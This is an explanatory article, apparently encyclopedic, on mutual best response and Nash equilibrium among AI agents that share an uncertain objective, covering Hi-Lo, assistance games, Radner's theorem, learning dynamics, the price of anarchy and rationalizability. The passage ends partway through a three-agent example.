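# Mutual Best Response Among AI Agents With a Shared but Uncertain Objective

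## The problem: one objective, several agents, no agreed plan

Several agents can want exactly the same thing and still work at cross purposes, because the best action for each depends on what the others do. Game theorists, who study such interdependent choices mathematically, say that agents are in a mutual best response, or Nash equilibrium, when each is doing the best it can given what the others are doing. The idea applies to AI when a designer gives one goal to several systems, or builds an assistant to serve a person's goal, and the parties have no common plan. Often the parties are also unsure what the goal is.

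### The Hi-Lo game

The smallest example is a game called Hi-Lo. Two agents simultaneously choose High or Low without communicating. Each gets 2 if both choose High, 1 if both choose Low, and 0 if they choose differently.

| | Partner chooses High | Partner chooses Low |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent chooses High** | 2 | 0 |
| **Agent chooses Low** | 0 | 1 |

Colman and Gold (2017) illustrate these numbers with a story in *Team reasoning*. Fire has trapped two children in one room of a building and a third child in another. Two neighbours break in at different points, each aware of the other. Each has time to reach only one room, and a rescue succeeds only if both go to the same one.

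In game theory, an agent is anything that makes choices, such as a person, a robot or a program. A strategy is an agent's complete rule for choosing. In Hi-Lo, where each agent moves once and learns nothing beforehand, a strategy is one of the two actions, or a probability of taking each. A profile is a set of strategies, one for each agent, and a payoff is a number that measures how good the resulting outcome is for an agent. Hi-Lo is a common-payoff game, meaning that each profile gives all agents the same payoff, so the table needs only one number per cell.

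The payoffs record what the agents prefer but not why. Sugden, in *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*, illustrates this with two footballers who both want their team to score. One may want a bonus and the other may care only about the team, but the payoff table is the same whatever their reasons, so selfishness cannot explain any trouble they have in choosing. David Hodgson had gone further in his 1967 work on utilitarianism. His payoffs measured the overall good and his players cared about nothing else, yet they still had the same difficulty choosing.

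An agent's best choice in Hi-Lo depends on its belief, which is the set of probabilities it assigns to its partner's possible actions. Let *p* be the probability that the partner chooses High. The expected payoff is 2*p* from choosing High and 1 − *p* from choosing Low. A best response is a strategy that maximises expected payoff given the agent's belief, so High is the best response when *p* is above one third and Low is the best response when *p* is below it. When *p* is exactly one third, both are best responses.

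A Nash equilibrium is a profile in which each agent's strategy is a best response to the strategies that the others actually use. For two agents with a shared payoff *u*, the profile (*a\**, *b\**) is an equilibrium when *u*(*a\**, *b\**) ≥ *u*(*a*, *b\**) for every strategy *a* open to the first agent, and *u*(*a\**, *b\**) ≥ *u*(*a\**, *b*) for every strategy *b* open to the second. The test changes one agent's strategy at a time and holds the other's fixed. Applied to both agents choosing High, it gives an equilibrium, since an agent that switched alone would bring the payoff down from 2 to 0. Both choosing Low passes as well: a lone switch would bring 1 down to 0. The mismatched profiles fail, because either agent could raise the payoff by moving to match the other. (There is a third equilibrium, in which each agent randomises and chooses High one time in three. Its expected payoff is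 two thirds, worse than either match.)

So both agents choosing Low is a mutual best response, although both know of an outcome that is twice as good for each of them. Neither can reach that outcome by changing only its own action.

### Best response needs a belief

Suppose a designer gives both agents the rule "best respond to your partner". To apply it, an agent needs a value for *p*, which the payoff table does not contain. The partner is following the same rule, so its action depends on what it believes the first agent will do, which is what the first agent is trying to decide. Colman and Gold point out that an agent has a reason to choose High only if it has a reason to expect High from its partner, and the partner is in the same position. The same reasoning supports Low equally well, because if each agent expects Low, each should choose it.

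In Sugden's football example, a pass to the right produces a goal 11 per cent of the time and a pass to the left 10 per cent, if the receiver runs the same way. If he doesn't, there is no chance of a goal. The coach tells both players to play right because that maximises the chance of scoring. One of them objects that right is a good move for him only if his team-mate also plays right, and that the coach has given the team-mate no more reason to do so than he has given him. The coach has explained what the two should do together, but the player wanted to know what to do himself, given what he expects of the other. In practice the coach's announcement would probably settle the matter, because each player heard the other receive it. But the players would then be relying on the announcement, and the difference between 10 and 11 per cent would not have settled it by itself.

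Colman and Gold call one argument for choosing High a fallacy. An agent that knows nothing about its partner might treat High and Low as equally likely. High then has an expected payoff of 1 and Low of one half, so the agent chooses High, and if both agents reason like this they get the best outcome. But if the argument were sound, an agent that reasons about its partner would realize that the partner could follow it too and would choose High for certain. This contradicts the assumption that the partner is equally likely to choose either.

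The objection is logically correct, but a designer who controls both agents can get around it in practice by giving each the fifty-fifty belief and preventing any further reflection. Both will then choose High. Their beliefs about each other will be wrong, but this does no harm because any *p* above one third leads to the same action. This approach builds coordination into both agents, so an agent that meets a partner of unknown design cannot rely on it.

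Colman and Gold trace the classical game-theoretic argument for expecting *some* equilibrium back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Suppose that exactly one profile is rational, and that the agents know this and know each other to be rational. Each can then predict what the other will do. If the profile were not a Nash equilibrium, at least one agent would be failing to best respond to a choice it had correctly predicted, which would be irrational. Hence a uniquely rational profile must be an equilibrium. But the argument assumes that only one profile is rational rather than proving it, and in Hi-Lo both matches are equilibria.

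Choosing among several equilibria is the problem of equilibrium selection. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten dealt with cases like Hi-Lo by adding an axiom that rational players choose the equilibrium that is better for everyone, if there is one. The axiom selects High, but only by making that choice part of the definition of rationality. According to Colman and Gold, Harsanyi and Selten admitted that the axiom was an unsatisfactory stopgap, and Harsanyi soon gave it up.

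In experiments, though, virtually everyone who plays Hi-Lo chooses High. Colman and Gold explain this by team reasoning, in which each player asks what "we" should do. In *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, Claus and Boutilier (1998) set up a game of the same shape for artificial agents. They observed that both matches are equilibria and wrote that they would expect the agents to play the better one. They saw a difficulty when the payoffs tie. If each match is worth 10 and each mismatch 0, neither agent has a reason to prefer one action to the other, and two agents that choose at random average 5.

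The two positions are closer than they look. Claus and Boutilier were describing agents that we could reasonably assume share a habit of aiming for the best joint action, and Hi-Lo is easy for agents with that habit. Colman and Gold object that the habit does not follow from best response. The assumption may be safe for two systems from the same laboratory. It is less safe for systems from different developers, and it fails for a partner with a known record of choosing Low, where the best response is also Low. A tie between the best joint actions is harder still, because the payoffs give even agents with the habit no reason to choose one over another.

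### Three kinds of uncertainty

Hi-Lo is a simplified case where the agents know nearly everything. Real agents with a shared goal may be uncertain about three different things, which are easy to confuse. Suppose two software agents are each writing half of a program for one user. They can choose between two data formats, and the halves work only if both use the same one.

The agents may be uncertain about the objective, in this case which format the user would prefer. They may be uncertain about the world, for instance about whether the user's computer can read the newer format. And each may be uncertain about which format the other agent will use. Game theorists call this last kind strategic uncertainty and usually group the other two as structural uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about what game the agents are in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game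 Theory* (2015) covers the branch of game theory that studies how players' choices depend on what one assumes about their beliefs and rationality.

An agent can reduce its uncertainty about the objective by asking the user or watching what the user does, and its uncertainty about the world by running a test. Neither kind of evidence bears directly on what the other agent will choose. That choice is also hard to gather evidence about, because it may depend on what the other agent expects the first agent to do.

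Now suppose that the user tells both agents her preference: the new format is worth 2 to her, the old one 1, and a mismatch 0. Each agent knows that the other heard this, and both know that her computer can read either format. No uncertainty remains about the objective or the world, so the agents are playing exactly Hi-Lo. They know which profile is best, but knowing this does not by itself give either agent a belief about what the other will do.

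Learning the objective can leave an agent's best action unchanged. Suppose both agents were told that the new format was better and settled on it. One of them then learns privately that the values are reversed, with the old format worth 2 and the new one worth 1. If its partner doesn't know this and will keep using the new format, switching to the old one produces a mismatch and a payoff of 0, while staying with the new one yields 1. The better-informed agent should therefore keep using the format it now knows is worse until it can tell its partner or otherwise get it to switch too.

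Giving every machine exactly the right objective would not reduce strategic uncertainty. This matters because people often see getting the objective right as the hard part of AI safety, and it may well be the hardest part.

### How the question reached AI

AI researchers first encountered the problem in planning. In *Planning, Learning and Coordination in Multiagent Decision Processes*, Boutilier (1996) asked how far methods built for a single decision-maker carry over to a group whose members share one utility function. He used a multiagent Markov decision process, in which the agents' joint action in each state yields a shared reward and influences the next state. A single agent can compute an optimal plan and follow it, but when more than one joint plan is optimal, agents that plan separately may follow parts of different plans. Boutilier discussed resolving this through conventions, either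 imposed from outside or learned by the agents, and proposed handling the problem state by state.

Three years later, Boutilier's *Sequential Optimality and Coordination in Multiagent Systems* (1999) pointed out that if agents might fail to coordinate in some state, it is no longer clear what reaching that state is worth, and without such values one cannot say which plan is optimal. A planner that assumes coordination values a state containing the tied game above at 10. If the agents will choose at random, the state is worth 5, and they would do better to take a safe alternative worth 6. But if they will play the game many times and stick with the first match they find, the later gains may outweigh the early failures. Boutilier proposed including the state of the coordination mechanism in the planning problem, so that agents can weigh their chances of coordinating, now and later, when deciding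 whether to enter such a situation.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) brought the question into AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people actually want. The paper models alignment as a common-payoff game between a person who knows the objective and a robot that must infer it, a set-up now also known as an assistance game. Its main technical result is that one can find the optimal pair of policies (strategies for a whole sequence of decisions) by solving a problem with a single decision-maker, an imaginary coordinator who gives both parties their instructions before the person learns the objective. This pair is the team optimum, the profile with the highest shared payoff that the agents' separate information allows.

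Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wrote that finding the optimal pair is not the same as "solving" the game, because a real robot has to deal with coordination problems and strategic uncertainty. The pair shows what the person and robot could achieve if they coordinated perfectly in advance. In a footnote, they noted that Boutilier's coordination problem arises when several pairs are optimal, and they left that case to future work.

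A person wants either tea or coffee and can tell a robot which only by pressing a red or a blue button. In one optimal pair of policies, the person presses red for tea and blue for coffee, and the robot interprets the buttons the same way. The reverse code works equally well. But if the person uses one code and the robot uses the other, the robot brings the wrong drink every time, even though each is following its half of an optimal pair.

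The paper's conclusion returns to the calculation's assumption that someone can program both actors to follow a set policy. It calls this "clearly infeasible in reality", since one of the actors is a person. The robot's designer controls only the robot's policy. The paper therefore names the process by which two independent actors "arrive at policies that are mutual best responses" as an important avenue for research.

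That open problem contains two questions. The first is whether we can expect a unique outcome, given what the agents want, what they know and how they reason or learn. The second is whether the outcome is good compared with the best the agents could have achieved with the same information. Answering yes to one does not settle the other. Two agents with a long shared history of choosing Low in Hi-Lo are predictable, but they get half the payoff they could have had. In the tied game, both equilibria are as good as possible, but two strangers will fail to coordinate half the time if they choose at random.

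## Nash equilibrium with a shared payoff, and how learning agents reach one

If a finite game with a shared payoff has only one Nash equilibrium, that equilibrium gives the highest payoff possible in the game.

### The best profile is always an equilibrium

A common-payoff game with finitely many agents and actions has finitely many pure profiles, in which no agent randomises, so at least one of them has the highest payoff. That profile is a Nash equilibrium, because an agent that switches alone cannot raise the payoff any further. No randomised profile does better, because its expected payoff is an average of the pure profiles' payoffs. Every such game therefore has a pure equilibrium, and if it has exactly one equilibrium, pure or mixed, that equilibrium is the profile with the highest payoff.

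Neither result holds for games in general. Rock-paper-scissors has no pure equilibrium. The prisoner's dilemma has a unique equilibrium, but both players prefer another outcome.

The argument still works when agents have private information, as long as each has only finitely many possible observations. A strategy then assigns an action to each observation, and there are finitely many strategies. With infinitely many actions, a best profile may not exist, since the payoff could keep rising without reaching a maximum. *On the Existence of Optimal Policies* (2014) gives conditions under which one exists, such as a bounded, continuous cost and compact sets of actions (closed and bounded, when actions are numbers), with a technical assumption about what the agents observe.

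A Nash equilibrium need not maximize the shared payoff, as both agents choosing Low in Hi-Lo shows. In team theory, the study of decision-makers who share an objective but not all their information, a Nash equilibrium with a shared payoff is called person-by-person optimal. Charalambous, Charalambous and Hadjicostis (2013), in *Team and Person-by-Person Optimality Conditions of Differential Decision Systems*, distinguish person-by-person optimality from team optimality, and Xu, Parisini and Malikopoulos (2025), in *When Does Selfishness Align with Team Goals?*, call it the weaker of the two.

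Nash equilibrium becomes a much weaker condition than team optimality as agents are added. Ten agents with two actions each have 1,024 joint action profiles. Checking that a profile is team-optimal requires comparing it with the other 1,023, while checking that it is an equilibrium requires only ten comparisons, one for each agent's alternative action.

### How many equilibria to expect

A simple model shows how common inferior equilibria could be. Let there be *n* agents with *k* actions each, and suppose a computer draws the payoff of every profile independently from the same continuous distribution, so that ties have probability zero. Each agent has *k* − 1 other actions, so a profile has *n*(*k* − 1) neighbours that one agent could reach by switching alone. The profile is an equilibrium exactly when its payoff is the highest in a group of *n*(*k* − 1) + 1, made up of itself and its neighbours.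 Each member of the group is equally likely to be the highest, so the probability is 1/(*n*(*k* − 1) + 1). There are *k*ⁿ profiles, and expected values add even when the events are not independent. The expected number of pure equilibria is therefore

*k*ⁿ / (*n*(*k* − 1) + 1).

For two agents with ten actions each, this is 100/19, or about 5.3. For ten agents with two actions each, it is 1,024/11, or about 93. For a single agent it is always 1, because the agent has exactly one best action when no payoffs are tied.

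Karelas, Lugosi and Zhang (2026), in *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games*, give the two-agent case of the formula and compare it with games in which the two players' payoffs are independent, where the expected number of pure equilibria is 1 however many actions there are. A shared payoff produces more equilibria because a profile that is good for one agent is also good for the other, so neither has a reason to leave it. Mimun, Quattropani and Scarsini (2022), in *Best-Response dynamics in two-person random games with correlated payoffs*, study the cases in between, where each profile gives both players the same payoff with probability *p* and independent payoffs otherwise. The expected number of equilibria changes linearly with *p* between the two extremes. With ten actions each and *p* at one half, it is about 3.1.

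Unlike random tables, real objectives often give similar joint actions similar payoffs, which should reduce the number of isolated peaks. But a task with many interchangeable codes or formats can have more equilibria than the formula predicts. The formula is best taken as a warning that a shared payoff without special structure will usually leave the agents with several equilibria, only one of which is the best.

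### Radner's theorem: when mutual best response is enough

Roy Radner proved in 1962 that in certain teams every mutual best response is team-optimal. *Convex Analysis in Decentralized Stochastic Control, Strategic Measures and Optimal Solutions* (2016) states a later version of the theorem for costs, which the team wants to minimize. Restated for payoffs, the theorem requires a static team, meaning one in which no agent's action affects what another agent observes. The actions must be real numbers or lists of them. Whatever the unknown facts turn out to be, the payoff must be a smooth and concave function of all the actions together, and the expected payoff must have an upper limit. Concave means that the payoff of a joint action halfway between two others is at least the average of their payoffs. If it is always greater than the average (strict concavity), the optimum is also unique.

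The reason is easiest to see without private information. When each agent is best responding, the shared payoff has zero slope in the direction of each agent's own action. If the payoff is smooth, its slope in any other direction is a combination of those slopes, so it is also zero. A concave payoff has zero slope in every direction only at its maximum. Private information replaces each action with a rule that turns observations into actions. In a static team, the rules do not affect what anyone observes, so the expected payoff is still concave in the rules and the same reasoning applies.

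Suppose two controllers each run a pump, and together the pumps should deliver *x* + *y* units of water above the usual amount, where *x* and *y* are the extra demands of two districts. The demands are independent and average zero. The first controller sees only *x* and chooses its extra output *a*, while the second sees only *y* and chooses *b*. Their shared payoff is −(*a* + *b* − *x* − *y*)² − *a*² − *b*², which penalises both a mismatch with demand and large changes in output. If the first controller expects the second's extra output to average zero, its best response is *a* = *x*/2, and likewise the second's is *b* = *y*/2. These rules are best responses to each other, and the payoff is strictly concave, so by Radner's theorem they are also the only team optimum. Controllers that adjusted their rules until neither could improve the payoff alone would therefore reach this optimum.

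An inferior equilibrium can exist when the payoff is concave but not smooth, or smooth but not concave. For the first case, suppose two agents choose effort levels between 0 and 1, and the payoff is the smaller of the two. This function is concave but not smooth where the efforts are equal. Both choosing 0 is an equilibrium, since extra effort by one agent achieves nothing, but both choosing 1 would raise the payoff from 0 to 1. For the second case, suppose the agents in Hi-Lo choose their probabilities *p* and *q* of playing High. The expected payoff 2*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) is smooth but saddle-shaped, so not concave, and both playing Low is still an inferior equilibrium.

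Radner's original version also had a technical requirement called local finiteness. According to *Optimal Solutions to Infinite-Player Stochastic Teams and Mean-Field Teams* (2018), this is too restrictive for some applications, and Krainak and colleagues had already found weaker conditions. For software agents choosing between two file formats, the more serious obstacle is that the theorem requires intermediate options, and there are none between the formats.

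### When actions carry signals

The restriction to static teams matters a great deal, as Hans Witsenhausen showed with a counterexample in 1968. Saldi (2023), in *Common Information Approach for Static Team Problems with Polish Spaces*, credits the counterexample with exposing the difficulties that decentralised information creates.

In one version, a number *x* is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 5. The first agent sees *x* exactly and can shift it by any amount *u*, for a penalty of 0.04*u*². The second agent sees the shifted number plus random noise with standard deviation 1, and has to guess the shifted number. The square of its error is added to the penalty, and both agents want the total to be low. The total is smooth and convex in the shift and the guess, so Radner's theorem seems to apply.

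If the first agent leaves the number alone, the second agent's best guess is 25/26 of what it sees, and the expected cost is about 0.96. The best pair of linear rules, in which the shift is proportional to *x* and the guess is proportional to the reading, lowers the expected cost only slightly. That pair is a mutual best response. If the guess is proportional to the reading, the shift that minimizes the expected cost is proportional to *x*. If the shift is proportional to *x*, the shifted number is still normally distributed, so the best guess is proportional to the reading.

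The agents can do far better with a code. The first agent moves every positive number to 5 and every negative number to −5, which adds about 0.40 to the average loss. The second agent can then nearly always tell which of the two numbers was sent, so its error almost disappears. The total loss falls from 0.96 to about 0.40. But if the agents start from the pair of strategies in which the first does nothing, neither can achieve this improvement by changing its own strategy alone. The loss rises to about 1.4 if only the first agent adopts the code while the second keeps scaling its reading by 25/26, and to more than 10 if only the second starts guessing 5 or −5.

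The first agent's action here both changes the number and gives the second agent information. What the second agent infers depends on the rule it expects the first to follow, so the expected loss is not convex in the pair of rules, even though it is convex in the actions. The same thing can happen whenever one agent observes another before acting.

Witsenhausen also devised a way of turning some dynamic teams into static ones. As *Convex Analysis in Decentralized Stochastic Control* explains, the method treats the observations as independent of the actions and moves the lost dependence into the cost function. This helps in proving that an optimum exists, but it does not remove inferior equilibria, because the strategies and their expected costs stay the same. If the original problem has an inferior equilibrium, so does the static one, and the new cost function must therefore violate at least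 one of the theorem's conditions.

### Improving one agent at a time

The simplest process by which agents can reach an equilibrium is best-response dynamics. The agents start from some profile and take turns, each switching to a best response if that would raise the shared payoff. Because every switch raises the payoff for all of them, the agents can never return to an earlier profile, and since there are only finitely many profiles, the process always stops. When it does, no agent can raise the payoff by switching alone, so the profile is an equilibrium.

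When payoffs conflict, agents can cycle through actions without settling on an equilibrium. Mimun and colleagues study random two-player games as the number of actions grows. They show that the probability that best-response dynamics reaches a pure equilibrium falls to zero if the players' payoffs are independent, but rises to one if the payoffs coincide in any fixed positive share of action profiles.

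The process is also fast in random common-payoff games. Karelas and colleagues find that with *m* actions per agent, the expected number of best-response paths of *k* steps is about 2*m*/*k*!. Even when each agent has a million actions, a game is unlikely to contain a path of eleven steps.

Which equilibrium the agents reach depends on where they start. *Basins of Attraction in Two-Player Random Ordinal Potential Games* (Collevecchio, Mimun and colleagues, 2024) calculates how many starting points lead to each equilibrium in large random games of this kind. With 100 actions each, its results give roughly 50 equilibria. Those near the top of the ranking each attract about 2.7 per cent of starting points, and those near the bottom about 1 per cent. From a random start, the agents reach about the 22nd best equilibrium on average. Best response therefore does only slightly better than picking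 one of the 50 at random, which would give about the 25th.

The same paper finds, more reassuringly, that even the worst equilibrium of a large random game is unlikely to rank much below *m* log *m* among the *m*² outcomes. For 100 actions that is about 460th out of 10,000, so all the equilibria are probably in roughly the top 5 per cent. An outcome is an equilibrium only if its payoff beats those of 198 independently drawn neighbours, which is unlikely when its payoff is low. This result depends on the payoffs being random, and a game with a few large penalties in the wrong places can have poor equilibria.

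The timing of updates also matters. If two agents in Hi-Lo start out mismatched and both best respond at the same moment, each switches to what the other was just doing, so they are mismatched again, and this can continue forever. Letting only one agent change at a time prevents this, as does having each agent skip some of its turns at random.

### Agents that learn from experience

Best-response dynamics assumes that each agent sees the other's current action and knows the payoffs. In fictitious play, a model of learning, an agent counts its partner's past actions, treats their frequencies as probabilities, and best responds to them. Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley proved in 1996 that in common-payoff games these beliefs approach an equilibrium.

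The guarantee covers the agents' beliefs, so their actual play can still fail to coordinate. Take the tied game from earlier, in which the agents get 10 if they both choose X or both choose Y, and 0 otherwise. Suppose one agent starts with counts of 1 for X and 0.5 for Y, and the other with 0.5 for X and 1 for Y. The first plays X and the second plays Y. Each adds the other's move to its counts, so the first now favours Y and the second X. They fail to match again, and keep switching in this way. The frequencies settle at fifty-fifty, which is an equilibrium of the game, and two agents who chose at random with those odds would average 5. These two get 0 every time because they always switch together. A little randomness in their choices would be enough to break the pattern.

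Independent reinforcement learners know even less, because they don't keep track of their partner. Each keeps a running estimate of the payoff from each of its own actions and mostly picks the action with the highest estimate. The partner is learning too, so the estimates average over changing behaviour, and the usual proofs for a single learner in a fixed environment don't apply. Much of the evidence comes from simulation. Karelas and colleagues describe experiments by Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer, who ran fictitious play, reinforcement learning and three other learning rules on random two-player games, from full conflict to full common interest. Whether a game contained best-response cycles predicted whether these rules converged. Common-payoff games without ties have no such cycles, so they are among the games most favourable to convergence, though convergence doesn't guarantee a good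 equilibrium.

### The climbing game

Claus and Boutilier devised a game in which learning leads step by step to the wrong place. Each of two agents has three actions, and the shared payoffs are:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Row 2** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **Row 3** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The best profile is row 1 with column 1, worth 11. There is one other pure equilibrium, row 2 with column 2, worth 7.

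Suppose neither agent knows anything about the other, and each assumes that its partner chooses at random. For the row agent, row 1 averages −6.3, row 2 averages −5.7 and row 3 averages 1.7, so it picks row 3. For the column agent, the averages are −6.3, −7.7 and 3.7, so it picks column 3, for a payoff of 5. From then on, both agents move at the same time, and each best responds to the other's last choice. The row agent's best response to column 3 is row 2, while the column agent's best response to row 3 is still column 3, so the payoff rises to 6. The column agent's best response to row 2 is column 2, which raises the payoff to 7, the lower peak. Neither agent then wants to move, because switching to row 1 or column 1 alone would lower the payoff by 37.

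Claus and Boutilier's reinforcement learners took essentially this route. They first settled on the outcome worth 5, then moved to the one worth 6 and finally the one worth 7 as they explored, and stayed there.

The penalties of −30 explain the result, because they make row 1 attractive only to an agent that is already fairly sure of its partner. If the row agent has ruled out column 3, row 1 is its best response only when it believes column 1 has a probability above 30/41, or about 73 per cent. The corresponding threshold for High in Hi-Lo was only one third, so an agent with a fifty-fifty guess about its partner would still choose High, whereas the same uncertainty in the climbing game leads the agent away from the best profile. Learning to avoid dominated actions (those that do worse than some alternative whatever the partner does) would not help, because the game has none. A Bayesian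 learner whose initial beliefs about its partner were close to uniform would also begin with row 3.

Some learners can reach the outcome worth 11. If the agents start from an actual profile and take turns, they reach it from a third of the starting points, those in which the agent that moves second begins with its first action. Starting with a cautious belief keeps the agents away from it, and a newly built learner with no data is likely to start that way.

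### How bad an equilibrium can be

The loss in the climbing game is 4 points out of 11, but in general such losses have no limit. If both choosing High in Hi-Lo is worth 1,000,000 instead of 2, both choosing Low is still an equilibrium worth 1. Computer scientists measure these losses with the price of anarchy, the ratio between the worst equilibrium and the optimum in a class of games. In *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games*, Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011) study players who minimise a mixture of their own cost and the total cost, with a weight α on the total. The players are selfish at α = 0 and care only about the total at α = 1, which makes the game a common-payoff game.

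In cost-sharing games, players choose which facilities to use, and the group pays for every facility in use. Suppose several players use a facility that costs 1,000 when one that costs 1 would serve them just as well. A player who switches alone raises the total to 1,001, because the others still use the expensive facility, so fully altruistic players don't switch. The expensive facility's cost can be set arbitrarily high, so the price of anarchy is unbounded for fully altruistic players, compared with *n* for *n* selfish players.

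Every equilibrium is worth at least half the optimum when the objective has diminishing returns. Here each agent contributes some resources, the payoff depends on the combined set, and adding a resource never hurts but helps less the more there is already (the payoff is a non-decreasing submodular function). To see why the bound holds, suppose we add to an equilibrium everything the agents would contribute in the optimum. The result is worth at least as much as the optimum. With diminishing returns, the total gain is at most the sum of what each agent's optimal contribution would add to the equilibrium contributions of the others. Because the agents are best responding, each of those amounts is at most what the agent's current contribution adds. By diminishing returns again, the amounts that the current contributions add sum to at most the value of the equilibrium. So the optimum is worth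 at most twice the equilibrium.

Chen and colleagues prove the factor of two for every level of altruism and show by example that it cannot be improved. A version of their example uses two cameras. The first can watch room A or room B, and the second can watch room A or be switched off. The payoff is the number of rooms in view. If the first camera watches A and the second is off, the payoff is 1, and changing either camera alone does not raise it. Pointing the first at B and the second at A would give 2.

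In linear atomic congestion games, the worst equilibrium can, surprisingly, be worse when all players care only about the total delay than when they are selfish. Agents in these games choose sets of resources, such as roads or machines, and the delay on each resource grows linearly with its number of users. "Atomic" means that each agent is a unit of noticeable size. Chen and colleagues report a tight bound of (5 + 4α)/(2 + α) on the ratio of total delay in the worst equilibrium to the least possible, and credit the original result to Caragiannis and colleagues. The bound is 5/2 for selfish players (α = 0), a figure that *On Linear Congestion Games with Altruistic Social Context* (2013) also gives, and 3 for players who all care only about the total (α = 1).

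A small example reaches the factor of 3. Three agents sit in a circle, and each owns three machines called A, B and C. Each user of a machine experiences a delay equal to the machine's number of users. An agent can run its job on its own three machines or borrow five others, namely the A and B machines of both other agents and the C machine of the next agent round the circle. If all three agents use their own machines, the total delay is 9. If all three borrow, every A and B machine has two users and every C machine has one, so the total delay is 27.

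If one agent goes back to its own machines while the others keep borrowing, its own delay falls from 9 to 8, but the combined delay of the other two rises by 1 because it now competes with them for those machines. A selfish agent would move, and the other two would then gain by following, which would bring the total down to 9. But the first move leaves the total at 27, so an agent that cares only about the total has no reason to make it. A slight extra penalty for using one's own machines would give it a reason to stay. If two agents moved together, the total would fall to 21.

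The altruistic agents are stuck because each counts the harm its move does to others, while the benefit depends on others moving too. Selfish agents do not do better in general, though. The two bounds describe the worst case in a whole class of games, and the best equilibrium improves with altruism. For selfish players, the total cost at the best equilibrium can still be about 1.58 times the optimum, according to *On Linear Congestion Games with Altruistic Social Context*, while fully altruistic players always have an equilibrium at the optimum. Even the worst case improves with altruism in simpler games where every agent has the same options and uses just one resource. For pure equilibria in these games, Chen and colleagues cite a bound of 4/(3 + α), which falls from 4/3 for selfish players to 1, the optimum, for fully altruistic ones.

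Tolls lead to the same trade-off. A planner can charge drivers for the delay they cause everyone else, which in effect gives all drivers the common objective. *Optimal Taxes in Atomic Congestion Games* (2019) finds that such tolls make the optimum an equilibrium but leave the worst equilibrium worse than it would be without tolls. When traffic is a continuous flow of infinitely many tiny drivers, the same tolls make every equilibrium optimal. No single driver's move then noticeably affects the others, and the total delay behaves like the smooth, bowl-shaped costs in Radner's theorem.

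The factors of 2 and 3 also apply to agents that never settle on an equilibrium. Chen and colleagues show that it is enough for each agent's average regret to shrink towards zero, where regret is how much better the agent would have done with the best single action in hindsight. Many standard learning algorithms meet this condition. In a linear congestion game, a team of such learners with a shared objective will have an average total delay of at most about three times the minimum in the long run.

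## Rationalizability: what agents can deduce without a convention

Learning takes many rounds of play, so agents that meet only once have to work out in advance what the others will do. Bernheim (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, and Pearce (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, independently studied what agents can deduce if they know the payoffs and know that everyone is rational, but have no shared history or convention. They called the strategies that such agents might choose rationalizable.

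### Removing actions step by step

The procedure begins with every action of every agent. The first round removes each action that is not a best response to any belief about what the others will do. Agents that know the others are rational now expect them to choose only from the remaining actions, so the second round removes each action that is not a best response to any belief of that kind. The rounds continue until one removes nothing, and the actions that remain are the rationalizable ones.

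Two agents share these payoffs:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| **Row 2** | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| **Row 3** | 1 | 5 | 6 |

The first round removes row 1, because row 2 has a higher payoff in every column. All three columns stay, since each is the best response to one of the rows. With row 1 gone, column 2 has a higher payoff than column 1 against both remaining rows, so column 1 goes next. Row 2 then goes because row 3 has a higher payoff in both remaining columns, and column 2 goes because column 3 has a higher payoff against row 3. Only row 3 and column 3 are left, with a payoff of 6.

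Each removal after the first requires another layer of belief. The row agent can discard row 1 without thinking about its partner. The column agent can discard column 1 only if it believes that the row agent is rational. To discard row 2, the row agent must believe that the column agent is rational and that the column agent believes the row agent is rational. The last removal requires one more layer.

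These layers can be fragile. Suppose the payoff for row 1 with column 2 is −100 instead of 1. The elimination runs as before. But if the column agent sees a 1 per cent chance of row 1, perhaps because of a bug, and otherwise expects row 2, its expected payoff is higher with column 1 (2.99) than with column 2 (2.96). When a mistake would greatly reduce the payoff, an agent must be nearly certain that its partner is rational to rely on the deduction.

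With two agents, an action is never a best response exactly when it is strictly dominated, meaning that some other strategy, possibly a random mix of actions, yields more whatever the partner does. Suppose one action always yields 1, a second yields 3 or 0 depending on the partner, and a third yields 0 or 3 in the opposite cases. Neither the second nor the third dominates the first, but choosing between them by coin toss yields 1.5 on average whatever the partner does, so the first action is strictly dominated.

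### What equilibrium adds

Bernheim derived the procedure from the premises that agents treat each other's choices as uncertain events and that it is common knowledge that every agent maximises its expected payoff given its beliefs. (Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.) Brandenburger and Dekel (1987), in *Rationalizability and Correlated Equilibria*, credit Tan and Werlang, and later work by Bernheim, with formal proofs that rationalizability is equivalent to common knowledge of rationality. Common belief in rationality is enough for the elimination, since an agent acts on what it believes.

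Nash equilibrium also requires the agents' beliefs about each other's strategies to be correct. *Aspects of Rationalizable Behaviour* (Hammond, 1991) describes equilibria as involving common "rational" expectations. In Hi-Lo, agent A may choose High because it expects B to choose High, while B chooses Low because it expects A to choose Low. Each can justify its forecast with an endless chain of further forecasts. For example, B expects A to choose Low because B thinks A expects B to choose Low, and so on. Both forecasts are wrong and the payoff is 0, even though neither agent has reasoned badly.

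Bernheim did not think repetition could give fully rational agents the missing beliefs. If they know they will play again, the series is one larger game, and they must choose their plans for it without seeing each other's. If they don't know, nothing connects one round to the next. Agents that use learning rules such as fictitious play avoid this difficulty by being less than fully rational, since they ignore that their partner is learning too.

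### Beliefs about several partners

With three or more agents, the result can depend on whether an agent may believe that its partners' choices are correlated. Bernheim ruled out such beliefs on the grounds that separate agents' choices cannot affect each other. Brandenburger and Dekel considered both possibilities and gave an example in which they lead to different outcomes.

In a version with a shared payoff, two agents each go north or south, while a third decides how to help. The third agent can send supplies for the first agent north or south, and the payoff is 1 if that agent goes the same way. It can instead send equipment, and the payoff is 0.7 if the first two agents go to the same place. In all other cases the payoff is 0.

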